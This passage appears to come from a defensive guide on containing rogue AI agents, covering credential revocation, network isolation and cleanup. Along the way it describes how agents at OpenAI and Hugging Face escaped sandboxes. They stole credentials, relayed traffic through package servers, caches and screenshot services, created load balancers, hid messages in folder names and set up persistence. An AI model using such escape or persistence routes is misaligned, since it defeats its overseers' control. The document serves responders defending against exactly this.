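Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". It revokes some other credentials much faster. Newer Gemini keys take about a minute, and keys for service accounts, which are accounts for programs, take about five seconds. Leon advises responders to treat deleting an ordinary Google API key as a 30-minute operation. An attacker could send requests faster than Leon did, so 23 minutes may not be the longest possible delay.

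### Methods and delays

The table below covers the main types of credential. The AWS row is based on AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the Kerberos row on Microsoft's *Reset the krbtgt password*, and the signing-key row on trackr.live's analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*. Kubernetes is the software that managed Hugging Face's clusters, Kerberos is the login system of most Windows networks, and SSH is the usual way to get a command line on a remote machine.

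| Credential | How to revoke it | Time until that works | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Delete it at the issuer | 8 to 23 minutes for Google's in Leon's trials; seconds for some others | Other credentials the agent made with it |
| OAuth access token | Wait for expiry, or send a signal that the service understands | 60 to 90 minutes at Microsoft, or up to 15 minutes with a signal | The refresh token |
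| OAuth refresh token | Revoke it at the issuer | The next time the program asks for an access token | Access tokens already issued |
| Signed web token | Wait for expiry, or remove the signing key | The token's remaining lifetime, or the time services take to drop the key | Sessions that a service opened after accepting the token |
| Temporary AWS credentials | Deny all the role's sessions issued before a set time | About 30 seconds, sometimes a few minutes | Later sessions and permanent keys |
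| Kubernetes service-account token | Delete the service account, or the container group to which the token is tied | The cluster's next check of the token | Tokens for other accounts, and access to services that check only the signature |
| Kerberos ticket | Reset the master account's password twice | At least 10 hours between the resets | Tickets that a server checks with its own password |
| SSH key | Remove the public key from every server that lists it | The next login to each server | Open sessions, and access to any server that responders overlooked |
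| Signing key | Remove the public key from every service that accepts it | Minutes to hours, depending on the service | Accounts the agent created with forged tokens |

An agent can often use one credential to obtain another of a different type. Netskope's *Securing AWS Temporary Tokens* warns that an attacker with a stolen AWS key can use it to obtain temporary tokens, which keep working after someone revokes the key. After dealing with a credential in the table, responders should therefore check which others the agent could have obtained with it.

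### Denying older AWS sessions

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that people and programs take on for a limited time. When one of them takes on a role, AWS issues temporary credentials and records the time. These credentials last an hour by default, and customers can extend this to 12 hours. Some other temporary credentials can last 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

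An administrator can end all of a role's sessions with one button. AWS then attaches a policy to the role that denies every action by credentials issued before a cutoff time. It sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future because the policy takes time to spread. If the retailer presses the button at 10:00:00 and the agent starts a new session at 10:00:20, the policy will block that session too. A session started at 10:01:00 will work normally. Legitimate programs can therefore log in again almost at once, but so can an agent that controls a machine entitled to the role.

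Thirty seconds may not be enough, because AWS also warns that policy changes can take a few minutes. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* attributes such delays to the time data takes to travel between servers and regions, and to servers using stored copies until they expire. Faults can make the delay longer. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023) reports that in December 2023, changes to identities and permissions spread more slowly than usual while existing credentials kept working. During that fault, an intruder could have kept access for longer than usual after someone tried to revoke it.

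Google Cloud has similar delays. According to Google's *Access change propagation*, a policy change takes about two minutes to take effect, but a change to a group's membership takes several minutes, potentially hours. Adding a member generally takes effect faster than removing one. A responder in a hurry should therefore deny the account access directly rather than remove it from the administrators' group.

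The delay is most dangerous if the agent has administrator rights, because the agent may undo the restriction before it takes effect. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* reports tests against an automated opponent with these rights. The usual ways of restricting a single identity failed, but an organisation-wide policy worked. Responders need to prepare this kind of policy in advance, and it doesn't apply to the organisation's central management account.

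The button affects only temporary credentials, so responders have to disable a user's permanent keys separately. If responders remove permissions from a role without explicitly denying access, a resource such as a storage folder may still grant the agent access directly.

### Resetting the Kerberos master account twice

In a Windows network, users log in once and receive a ticket, which their computers exchange for further tickets to file servers and other services. The servers that handle logins, called domain controllers, protect these login tickets with a key derived from the password of an account called krbtgt. An agent that steals this key can forge a login ticket for any user. CERT-EU's *Security Whitepaper 2014-007* (2014) points out that resetting the impersonated user's password doesn't invalidate the forged ticket.

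Resetting krbtgt's password twice stops the agent's forged tickets from working. One reset isn't enough, because domain controllers accept tickets made with either of the two most recent passwords. Suppose the agent has stolen the key derived from password A. After one reset, the current password is B and the previous one is A, so the forged tickets still work. After a second reset, the two most recent passwords are C and B, so tickets forged with A's key fail.

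Microsoft tells administrators to wait ten hours between the resets. Ten hours is the default maximum lifetime of a ticket, so by then legitimate users have replaced the tickets they got under A. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) gives the same minimum and explains that the first change has to reach every domain controller before the second is made.

At the average rate of the busiest day at Hugging Face, an agent would take about 3,200 actions in ten hours. Two resets in quick succession would stop the forged tickets much sooner, but they would also invalidate the legitimate ones. FRSecure's *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* recommends never doing this, because administrators have to restart application servers or their services, the domain controllers may get out of sync, and the restarts can destroy evidence. Shaikh and Garg, who work at Microsoft,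 write that waiting ten hours between resets can greatly reduce disruption but may not improve security.

I think FRSecure's rule is too strict when an agent is actively using forged tickets. If responders can keep the agent away from the network for ten hours by other means, they should wait. If they can't, a day of restarting servers may do less harm than ten more hours of an intruder who can pose as anyone.

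Neither schedule works if the agent controls a domain controller, since it can copy the new key after each reset. Shaikh and Garg therefore say the resets should come after all the back doors are closed. The resets also don't invalidate every forged ticket. WithSecure's *Keeping the attackers out* (2022) explains that a file server checks tickets locally with the password of its own service account. An agent that has stolen that password can forge tickets for that server until somebody changes the password.

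### Replacing a signing key

Services that accept signed tokens keep a list of the issuer's public keys. In a routine replacement, the issuer adds a new key to the list, starts signing with it, and removes the old key once all the old tokens have expired, so users don't notice anything. If the signing key is stolen, the issuer has to remove the old key immediately, because forged tokens would work for as long as it stayed on the list. Every legitimate token signed with that key then fails too, because the forged tokens also carry a correct signature and services can't tell them apart.

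Services may keep accepting a key after the issuer removes it from its list. According to trackr.live, many services store a copy of the list and update it only when they encounter an unfamiliar key or at set intervals, which may be hours long. Suppose the retailer removes a stolen key at 10:00, and three of its services update their copies every five minutes, every hour and every twelve hours. The slowest service may accept forged tokens until 22:00 unless somebody clears its stored copy. Most companies have never written these intervals down, according to trackr.live, so responders may have to look them up during an incident.

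According to trackr.live, a short token lifetime can end the exposure earlier. This works for a single forged token, but not if the agent keeps making new ones with the stolen key.

Forged tokens also don't appear in the issuer's records, so responders can't cancel them one by one. But if the issuer records the serial number of every token it makes, services could report any number that isn't in the records. Delinea's conclusion that detection "has nothing to work with" is therefore too pessimistic. However, a company has to set up this check before the theft, and the check brings back the lookup that self-contained tokens avoid.

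A company can make the key much harder to steal by keeping it in a separate system that signs tokens on request and never releases the key. But an agent that takes over the program that issues tokens can still request signatures. trackr.live recommends putting a small service between the program and the signing system to reject requests unless the token's holder, purpose and lifetime are within set limits. Revocation is also easier with this setup, because responders can withdraw the program's permission to request signatures without replacing the key. They then only have to deal with the tokens the agent has already obtained.

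### Working out the order

Suppose the host that the agent controls at the retailer also runs a backup program with a token that can read the retailer's secret store. The store holds the signing key for the staff login system. The agent has followed this chain and used the key to forge an administrator token. In the following graph, an arrow means that whoever has the item on its left can get the current version of the item on its right.

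host → backup token → secret store → signing key → administrator token

Responders will probably notice the administrator token first, because the agent is using it. Suppose they revoke it and then work backwards, and each revocation takes effect immediately.

| Time | What the retailer does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Revokes the administrator token | Forges another with the signing key |
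| 10:10 | Replaces the signing key and puts the new one in the store | Reads the new key with the backup token |
| 10:20 | Revokes the backup token and issues a new one | Reads the new token on the host |
| 10:30 | Rebuilds the host | Carries on from the customer cluster with the new token and the new key |

Each step was sensible by itself, but after half an hour of work the agent has lost only the host and has the newest version of everything else.

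If an arrow runs from A to B, replacing B achieves nothing while the agent can still use A. The retailer therefore has to start at the left, and the revocation of A has to take effect before anyone issues a new B. If the retailer revokes A at time t_A and this takes d_A to work, the earliest safe time for the new B is

t_B = t_A + d_A

Doing this one item at a time can be slow because the delays add up. Suppose it takes 2 minutes to cut off the host, up to 60 minutes until the store rejects the old backup token, and up to 30 minutes until every service drops the old signing key. In that case, the agent can use forged tokens for up to 92 minutes.

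The retailer can shorten this by blocking the arrows first. It cuts off the host and closes the secret store to everyone except responders on clean machines. We assume this also takes 2 minutes. The backup token can then no longer read the store, even though it hasn't expired. Next, the retailer can revoke the backup token and remove the signing key at the same time, so the forged tokens stop working after at most 32 minutes. After 62 minutes the old backup token has stopped working too, and the store can reopen.

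This gives a general order:

1. Close every route by which the agent could obtain credentials. This means cutting off the machines it controls, stopping the systems that issue tokens, and closing the secret stores.
2. Revoke everything the agent could have obtained through those routes, including accounts and tokens it may have made itself, and wait for the longest delay.
3. Rebuild the machines, give them new credentials, and bring the services back.

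Blocking first also works when the chain loops. An administrator token at the end of the chain may let the agent start a program on the host, where the chain began. If the retailer then removes the items one at a time, in any order, the agent can use one it still has to regain one it lost. The retailer has to block the whole loop at once before removing anything.

The graph for Hugging Face was much larger. Delinea divides the agents' route into twelve steps and counts ten of them as reading a credential or other data. In the other two, the agents made tokens with something they had already read. They requested the 24-hour tokens through the cluster's normal procedure, so cancelling those tokens without closing the procedure would not have stopped the agents from getting new ones.

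The agents also read a single record that held 136 keys. Responders have to treat all of them as stolen, even if the logs show that the agents used only two or three. The agents used one of them, the key to the company's private network, to register devices 181 times. Revoking a key of this kind normally prevents new registrations but leaves the registered devices connected, so responders have to remove those too.

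Responders won't usually know the whole graph, but they can use the permissions of each machine and program to work out what the agent could have read, without waiting for proof that it did. When a flaw lets an intruder read a program's files, Delinea's rule is to treat every credential the program holds as exposed. Replacing credentials that the agent never touched takes some extra work, but missing an exposed one can undo the retailer's whole clean-up.

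### Short-lived credentials

If credentials expire quickly, a stolen copy soon stops working. The 14 Hugging Face tokens that an agent found in a public dataset would have been useless to it if they had expired. A short lifetime also speeds up clean-up, since responders who can't revoke a self-contained token have to wait for it to expire. With a lifetime of 15 minutes instead of 24 hours, they could reopen services the same morning.

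Short credential lifetimes help much less while the agent still has a foothold. Kubernetes replaces a program's token before it expires, so an agent on the host only has to read the new one from the same place. In the retailer's graph, the arrow from the host to the backup token remains however often the token changes.

An agent may also need a credential for only a few minutes. At Hugging Face, the agents logged in to an internal database six minutes after taking control of the host. They used a permanent password, but even the shortest-lived AWS credentials, which last 15 minutes, would have given them enough time.

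Very short token lifetimes can also cause outages. If every program needs a new token every 15 minutes, a 20-minute failure of the system that issues tokens will stop them all, including those responders need. For most systems, an hour seems a reasonable compromise if responders can also block requests for new tokens quickly.

### Signals that end a session early

An issuer can also notify services that they should stop accepting a token. Microsoft's system for this, Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), has been generally available since January 2022. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Microsoft's identity service and the services that accept its tokens notify each other directly of security-relevant changes, so a service can reject an unexpired token with a valid signature.

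According to *Continuous access evaluation*, in Microsoft's identity service documentation, the service aims to respond to events such as the disabling of an account in near real time, but can take up to 15 minutes. Rules limiting which internet addresses a user may connect from take effect instantly. Such a rule can stop an agent that has copied a token to its own machine, even before anyone has noticed the theft, but not one that uses the token on the victim's machine.

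Microsoft gives programs that support CAE much longer tokens, lasting up to 28 hours. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, prefers this arrangement because responders can end a long token at any time, whereas they can't stop the one-hour token of a program without CAE until it needs renewing. Office 365 for IT Pros, in *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), is more doubtful about the longer lifetimes.

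I think the answer depends on how soon somebody notices the theft. Continuous access evaluation (CAE) lets responders cut off a stolen access token sooner, but the token lasts longer if nobody revokes it. Suppose the agent steals only an access token. If responders react after ten minutes, CAE ends the agent's access within 25 minutes of the theft, while an ordinary token could last for an hour or more. If nobody notices for two days, as at Hugging Face, the agent could use the ordinary token for about an hour and the CAE token for up to 28 hours, unless a location rule blocks it first.

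Companies that use services from several providers need signals that work across those providers. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved the final version of its Shared Signals Framework, along with two standards for the messages it carries. One of these, *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, includes a message for a revoked session and covers "robotic users" as well as human ones. If the retailer's staff logins came from one company and its payroll service from another, the login company could notify the payroll service that it had revoked a session.

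The delay for these signals varies. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, show that a sender can push messages to the receiver or the receiver can fetch them, and that the receiver acknowledges them. If the payroll service fetches its messages every ten minutes, it may take up to ten minutes to receive a revocation. The receiver also decides how to respond. For example, SGNL, an identity security company, says a service that learns of a changed password may require a new login or let the user continue with limited access. Before relying on a signal, a company should send a test revocation and measure how long each service takes to refuse the old session.

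Shared signals can end a stolen account's sessions within minutes but, as with short lifetimes, an agent that still controls the host can start another session with whatever credential it finds there. The agent may also hold credentials that no shared signal covers, such as SSH keys and database passwords.

### Outages and the responders' own credentials

All the broad revocations in this section also affect legitimate users. When a company revokes an AWS role's sessions, everyone using that role loses access and may lose unsaved work. AWS's command-line tool keeps its stored credentials until they expire, so staff may get errors until they clear those credentials by hand. After the second Kerberos reset, every machine may ask the domain controllers for new tickets at once. CISA warns that some non-Windows machines may be unable to get a new ticket until the old one expires.

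The outage grows with the number of programs that share a credential. Revoking the credential that Hugging Face's clusters shared would have affected all of them, not just the one the agents were in. If each cluster has its own credential, responders can cut off one and leave the rest running. AWS can also deny a single session without affecting the role's other users, but this is safe only if responders are confident that the agent has no other session.

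Responders are likely to hesitate to revoke credentials if doing so would stop the whole business. They can prepare by listing which services depend on each important credential and by practicing replacing them on a quiet day. A company that has never changed its krbtgt password should expect trouble because, as CISA notes, its domain controllers may rely on outdated encryption and fail to copy the new password to each other.

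The list of credentials to revoke must include those of the security tools. Monitoring sensors, backup programs and remote administration tools often have access to nearly every machine, so their credentials are useful to an agent. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI gained tokens for the services that managed the company's secrets and cloud identities. With such tokens, an agent may be able to read each new password as responders store it, or restore an account they have disabled. These credentials belong near the left of the graph, so responders should revoke them before the ordinary ones, and do so from machines the agent has never reached.

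Responders have to revoke credentials without losing their own monitoring or access. If they revoke a sensor's credential before its replacement is ready, the sensor may stop reporting while the agent is still active. They can avoid this by replacing credentials in small groups and checking that each sensor reports again before continuing. They also need an emergency administrator account whose password isn't in the secret store, because closing the store would otherwise lock them out too.

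## Does isolating the network hold the agent in place?

A revoked credential may keep working for minutes or hours, but an agent can't use it without reaching a service that accepts it. Responders can therefore cut network paths while they wait for revocations to take effect. How well this works depends largely on what the company built beforehand.

Segmentation is done before any intrusion. The retailer finds out which machines need to exchange data and sets its firewalls to reject everything else. In Schwartau's terms this lengthens P, because an agent in the invoice cluster has to get past a boundary before it can reach the customer database. Emergency isolation happens during the intrusion. Responders cut off a machine or a cluster from everything except their own connections, and the time this takes is part of R. At that point, a company without internal boundaries is left with either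 isolating individual machines, and perhaps missing some, or disconnecting everything.

### Host, cluster and cloud network

A firewall running on the host itself might normally accept connections from only a few other machines, and in an emergency responders can make it drop all traffic but their own. An agent with full control of the host can undo that change, so a barrier outside the machine is more reliable.

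Container clusters have network policies, which list the connections that a pod (a group of containers sharing a network address) may open or accept. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a pod with no policy can connect to anything. When several policies apply to a pod, their permissions add up, and no policy can explicitly forbid a connection. Adding a deny-all policy therefore doesn't block connections that older policies allow, so responders have to remove those policies too. A new policy has no effect if the cluster has no software to enforce it.

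Policies also have gaps that matter once an agent has taken over a host. They can't block traffic between a pod and its own host, and most enforcement software can't apply them to pods that use the host's network address. Early on 12 July, agents at Hugging Face started a privileged pod of this kind in one of the company's clusters.

In a cloud network, the provider's firewalls sit outside the customer's machines, so an agent needs cloud credentials to change the firewall rules. On AWS, a security group filters traffic for individual machines, and a network access control list (network ACL) filters traffic for a whole subnet (a range of addresses within the network). According to AWS's *Security group rules*, a machine in several groups gets the permissions of all of them, so adding a strict quarantine group changes nothing until responders remove the machine from its old groups. On Microsoft's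 Azure, the default rules allow all traffic within a virtual network and out to the internet, so a company that never changed them has no segmentation within that network.

### Connections that survive a new rule

Many firewalls check their rules only when a connection opens, then record the connection and let its later traffic through. If the retailer removes the rule that let the invoice host reach an outside address, the agent can't open a new connection to that address but may keep using one it already has open.

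The effect of changing a rule varies by platform. The table below draws on AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, Microsoft's description of Azure's security rules, Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*, T-Systems' *Does a Security Group Rule or a Firewall Rule Immediately Take Effect*, Red Hat's *Bug 2097324* and the Kubernetes page.

| What responders change | What happens to open connections |
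|---|---|
| AWS security group | Recorded connections continue until they time out |
| AWS network ACL | A rule that blocks either direction breaks them |
| Azure network security group | They continue |
| Huawei Cloud security group | Inbound changes apply at once, outbound changes only to new connections |
| T-Systems security group | The change applies at once |
| T-Systems subnet firewall | The change takes about 120 seconds |
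| Red Hat OpenStack 16.2, with one of its network drivers | They continue until one side ends them |
| Kubernetes network policy | It depends on the software that enforces the policy |

On AWS, a responder can use the subnet's list to cut connections immediately, but on T-Systems' cloud that list is the slower tool. Kubernetes lets whoever writes the enforcement software decide whether a new policy affects open connections. Kindnet's *Network Policies* describes one such program, which inspects the first packet of a connection and stores the verdict. With that design, an open connection may well continue after a new policy forbids it.

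On AWS, the timeout doesn't cut off an active intruder because it applies only to idle connections. The default is five days on most types of machine and 350 seconds on the newest. An agent that sends something every minute can keep its connection open under either.

AWS doesn't track every connection. If a machine's rules allow a type of traffic to and from any address, AWS generally doesn't track it, and removing the rule stops it at once. If the rule names particular addresses, AWS tracks the connection and lets it continue after the rule is removed. A company with narrower rules can therefore find it harder to cut off an intruder. AWS also tracks all connections through some shared components, including the gateways that let machines without a public address reach the internet.

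### Closing the sessions and checking

Responders should block new connections before they close the old ones, or the agent will reconnect in between.

1. **Block new connections** at a point the agent doesn't control. If responders need remote access, they permit their own address first.
2. **End the open connections** with whatever works on that platform. On AWS this can be a network ACL, although it also cuts off other machines in the subnet. Elsewhere responders may have to clear the firewall's record of connections, stop the program that holds the connection, or end the session at the other end.
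3. **Read the rules back.** AWS notes that in a customer's default network, a request to remove a rule returns no error if its details don't match an existing rule. The rule then stays in place, so AWS recommends listing the group's rules afterwards.
4. **Measure the traffic** from outside the machine, because an agent that controls the host can falsify the host's own list of connections. No data should pass in either direction, and a test connection should fail.
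5. **Measure again** a few minutes later, since rule changes can take time to reach every machine.

The fourth step takes more work in Kubernetes. Its API doesn't show when a policy has taken effect, and network policies can't log the connections they block. Responders can start a test pod with the same labels as the suspect pod and try to connect from it, but this only tests new connections. They still have to check the traffic for connections that were already open, or delete the suspect pod.

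A user of Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines, describes what happens without such a check in the forum post *iptables not dropping existing connections when rule disabled*. After the user disabled a rule, the open connection continued, and nothing on the screen showed that it was still open. Only a reboot ended it. This is one person's report, but it matches what several of the cloud providers document.

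### Indirect paths

Even with every direct connection closed, an agent can get something else to connect on its behalf. The July agents used OpenAI's package server this way. In *17,600 Actions* (2026), Docker writes, "The permitted service was the escape path." Docker sells isolated environments for agents but concedes that they don't fix a vulnerable service that an agent is allowed to contact.

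OpenAI's agents found several other routes:

- **A shared web cache.** Some research runs could fetch web pages through a central service. On 26 May, agents used it to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's public site, and then sent a Google search through the relay.
- **Trusted public services.** Agents combined a site for testing web requests with a site that takes screenshots of web pages. The screenshot service's browser fetched the data, and the agents read it out of the picture.
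- **The cloud's control interface.** On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created load balancers, which pass internet traffic to machines inside. An agent with such permissions doesn't need to find a gap in the boundary, because it can make one.
- **The target's private network.** Agents enrolled their launchpad at Modal in Hugging Face's private network and got around the network restrictions on its source code.

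A permitted destination can also belong to the target. Hugging Face's workers processed datasets from the company's own site, and the agents' control script fetched its commands from the same site. A rule that let the workers contact only that site would probably have left the agents' channel open.

Cloud providers exempt some of their own services from the customer's network rules. AWS security groups don't filter name lookups sent to AWS's built-in resolver, so an intruder can send out small amounts of data by hiding it in the names it looks up. By default, Azure exempts name lookups and the address from which a machine gets information about itself, including cloud credentials. Responders can block this traffic on both platforms, but they need a separate firewall or a special rule.

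### A small reachability graph

Suppose the retailer's two clusters install software from a shared package server, and the agent controls the invoice host. In the list below, an arrow means that data can flow from left to right, whichever side opens the connection.

- invoice host → internet
- invoice host → customer cluster
- invoice host → package server
- package server → internet
- package server → customer cluster

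The last arrow exists because the customer cluster runs whatever software it downloads from the server.

| Links the retailer has blocked | Routes left to the internet | Routes left to the customer cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | Direct, or through the package server | Direct, or through the package server |
| Both direct links | Through the package server | Through the package server |
| Both direct links and package server → internet | None | Through the package server |
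| Both direct links and invoice host → package server | None | None |

Blocking both direct links may slow the agent down, but it can still reach every destination. Blocking the link between the host and the package server as well closes both remaining routes. This disrupts little, because the host doesn't need new software while it is waiting for a rebuild. If the agent has already taken over the package server, though, it can reach the internet and the customer cluster from there, so the retailer has to cut the server's links to both as well.

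A test of direct connections would have missed the problem. After the first two blocks, the invoice host can reach only the package server in one step, but it can reach everything in two. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) describes a measure that accounts for this by calculating how far an attacker gets within a chosen number of steps.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) argues that responders can hardly decide which machine to quarantine without a map of who can log in where. Real networks' maps are far too large to draw by hand. One dataset of real network traffic used in the paper covers 17,684 machines and 12,425 users. Companies need to build such a map in advance and keep it current.

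*Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) reproduced the problem with three virtual machines. The firewall let one computer reach a server and blocked a second, but the two computers could still reach each other. An attacker on the blocked computer reached the server in all seven variants of the attack. The researchers then added a system that attaches each user's permissions to the traffic, so access no longer depended only on which machine a connection came from. All seven attacks failed, and legitimate traffic kept 99.9% of its speed. The test used only three machines and no AI attacker. An agent that takes over an account with permission to reach the server would presumably still get in.

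### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the package server and deleted the private links between its research containers and the web cache. It also prevented new internet-facing load balancers from being created and required every research workload to run in a small virtual machine, which separates the workload from the host more strongly than a container does.

The permanent design has two layers of network isolation for risky workloads. One controls what the virtual machine can reach, and the other applies separate rules in the surrounding cluster. Traffic may go only to approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, although some can use a cache of internet content. Other research workloads may have the cache fetch live pages, but only case by case. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services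 from changing their own network boundaries or creating new ways out.

OpenAI describes the two layers as independent, and the value of having two depends on that. Suppose each layer has a 2% chance of containing a gap that an agent can use. If the gaps are unrelated, the chance that both layers have one is 0.04%. But both layers have to let traffic through to one service, the cache. If the cache also has a 2% chance of containing a usable flaw, the total risk is about 2.04%, and nearly all of it comes from the cache.

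The redesign's success therefore depends mainly on what OpenAI does with the remaining services, which it says it is isolating, restricting or replacing. A cache that only returns stored copies would be much harder to escape through than the old package server, because it would not contact outside addresses at an agent's request. It would also have to prevent agents from storing anything where other agents can read it, since the July agents left messages in folder names. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the boundaries regularly, but it has not published results showing how well the new design contains agents.

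### Tests against AI attackers

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, on simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker had 60 minutes to collect hidden pieces of data called flags.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| AI defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
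| AI defenders covering every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The zeros overstate how well the defense worked. On the larger network, the defenders set every machine to drop incoming traffic, which made every server unreachable. This kept the attacker from gaining anything, but it would also have shut out customers, and the score doesn't count that loss of service. The middle row resembles the reachability graph. On the smaller network, the attacker avoided the defended web server and entered through another web server with the same flaw.

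The researchers also used two more realistic networks, where the defender could start 30 minutes early. On one, modelled on a hospital operator and a government agency, the defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked its address 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the block and took over no machines. On the other, an ordinary company network, the defender did not stop the attacker, but the attack took about 12 hours instead of 4. The defender had changed the administrators' passwords, but the monitoring system had logged the commands. The attacker logged in to that system with its factory password and read the new administrator passwords in the logs.

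*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 repeats of the contest, ten on each of the same two networks. The attacker broke into the company network in all ten runs and took over between 2 and 12 machines. In the ten runs on the hospital and government network, the defenders either held the network or reached a stalemate. The researchers conclude that network layout decided the outcome, because the hospital and government network had stricter boundaries between its parts.

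The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. The company network had factory passwords on its firewalls and monitoring tools, staff had reused passwords, and the domain controller stored passwords in a recoverable form. The network also had seven segments, although the paper calls it flat. Passwords clearly mattered, since the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines from one defending model and 9.8 from another that mostly failed to change the factory passwords. In eight of the ten runs, the attacker took over the defender's own management tool and sent commands through it. Segmentation would not stop that if the tool has to reach every segment.

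The short test also helped the defenders. Each attack lasted about five and a half hours, whereas in the earlier study the same model took about 48 hours over five sessions to take over the undefended hospital and government network. The boundaries may only have delayed the attacker until the test ended, though a delay is still useful if somebody uses it to respond.

None of these tests isolates the effect of segmentation on an AI attacker. That would require two copies of one network with the same passwords, flaws and defender, where only one copy has firewalls between its parts. *How segmented is my network?* cites an earlier experiment in which a simulated attack produced less lateral movement in a segmented network than in a flat one, but the paper doesn't describe the attacker as an AI.

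*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether five AI models could set up persistence in 128 tasks, with the systems' built-in security controls off and then on. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40.6% of the tasks without the controls and 13.3% with them, and the other models' success rates fell by 13 to 30 percentage points. The agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error. This suggests that a barrier can delay an agent even if a person would soon recognise it and look for a way around. The same design would suit a test of network isolation, but most of the barriers here were rules on single systems, not between networks.

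Cutting off the internet may also be less effective in future. In the cases described so far, the model ran outside the target, so the agent needed a connection to it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that spreads between machines and gets its decisions from a model running inside the network. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm had seven days in each of fifteen runs and copied itself to an average of 20.4 of 33 machines. The network was deliberately vulnerable, so the worm might not spread as far in a typical company. But such a worm would keep running after responders cut the internet connection, so they would need barriers between machines, known as segmentation. The summary lists segmentation among the measures that would break the worm's paths, but reports no test of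 it.

### What isolation costs

Isolation breaks legitimate services, sometimes in unexpected ways. A Kubernetes policy that denies all outbound traffic also blocks name lookups, so programs may fail even when a second policy permits the connections they need. Permanent restrictions cause more regular disruption. Docker notes that narrow rules for outbound traffic break legitimate software installations, and that teams will be tempted to loosen the rules until the installations work again. Teams see these failures the same day, but they don't see the harm from loose rules until an intrusion.

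Responders can also lock themselves out. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one AI defender told a server to drop all traffic before adding the rule allowing its own access. Another switched off password logins on its own machine without first installing a key, and could do nothing for the rest of the exercise. People make the same mistakes under pressure. A safer method is to allow the responders' address first, test access from a second session, and set the new rules to expire after ten minutes unless somebody confirms them. Responders also need a way in that doesn't use the network they are closing, such as the cloud provider's console. An agent can use any of these entrances too, so each one needs new credentials.

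Switching a machine off ends all its connections immediately but erases its memory, which may hold the agent's running programs, its open connections and the keys it used to encrypt stolen data. A copy of a worker's memory might have saved Hugging Face's engineers some of the work of breaking the agents' encryption. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved only its package server's storage, which kept the files but not the memory. Pausing a virtual machine can preserve both. Network isolation won't stop a program that is already deleting or encrypting files on the machine. In that case, responders who can't pause the machine should switch it off and accept the lost evidence.

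## What can be undone, and what has to be rebuilt?

Interrupting the agent does not undo what it has already done. It may have changed settings, sent messages, created accounts or copied data. Responders can reverse some of these actions and compensate for others, but some are permanent.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Suppose the retailer's agent did four things before it lost its access.

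| What the agent did | Can the retailer undo it? | What the retailer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a port in the firewall | Yes | Restore the old rule | Whatever passed through while the port was open |
| Emailed customers false bank details | No, but it can compensate | Send a correction and ask the bank to recall payments | Payments the bank can't recover |
| Copied the deployment key | No | Revoke the key | A worthless copy |
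| Copied customers' dates of birth | No | Warn the customers | A copy that stays useful |

Nobody can make an attacker give back a copy, so both thefts are permanent. The retailer can make the stolen key useless, but it can't change customers' dates of birth, so it can only offer those customers some form of compensation. Course notes from the University of Washington give the example of free credit monitoring after a data breach.

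*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces its classification of agent actions to the saga, a 1987 database technique that pairs each step of a long transaction with another step to compensate for it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever makes the repair must already have permission to write that state back, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. The firewall rule meets the last condition only if nobody used the open port.

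Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that companies can connect to agents. Of the 203 that change anything, they rated 115, or 57%, as irreversible. These ratings are drafts. When one of them reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, the new rating matched the draft for only 75 and was more pessimistic for 67. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), from a company that sells AI governance software, claims that organisations usually find their list of irreversible actions shorter than expected, but gives no figures. A company should therefore rate its own tools before an incident rather than rely on either claim.

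Some compensating actions have a deadline. Kovrr notes that a transfer of funds may be reversible only within a certain window, so the retailer should call its bank before it cleans up firewall rules on a network it has already isolated.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) warns against giving users the illusion that they can undo everything. Before a rollback, the system it describes shows which steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for. Responders could give their managers the same kind of list, because managers may take "restored from backup" to mean that the stolen data is safe again.

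### Five ways back in

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion investigated by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A human attacker used AI agents to break into a company and then demanded a ransom.

The agents got in through a public web service and searched the company's code for passwords and tokens that programmers had left there. Some of these tokens gave access to the system that stored the company's secrets, including its main administrator credentials. From there the agents got into the build pipeline, which automatically turns code into running software, and took cloud keys from it.

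They set up persistence in five places. Unit 42 doesn't describe the individual arrangements, but persistence in these places normally works as follows.

| Place | How the intruder gets back in |
|---|---|
| SSH keys | The server accepts a key that the intruder added |
| Serverless functions (small programs the cloud provider runs on demand) | A timer or an event starts the intruder's code |
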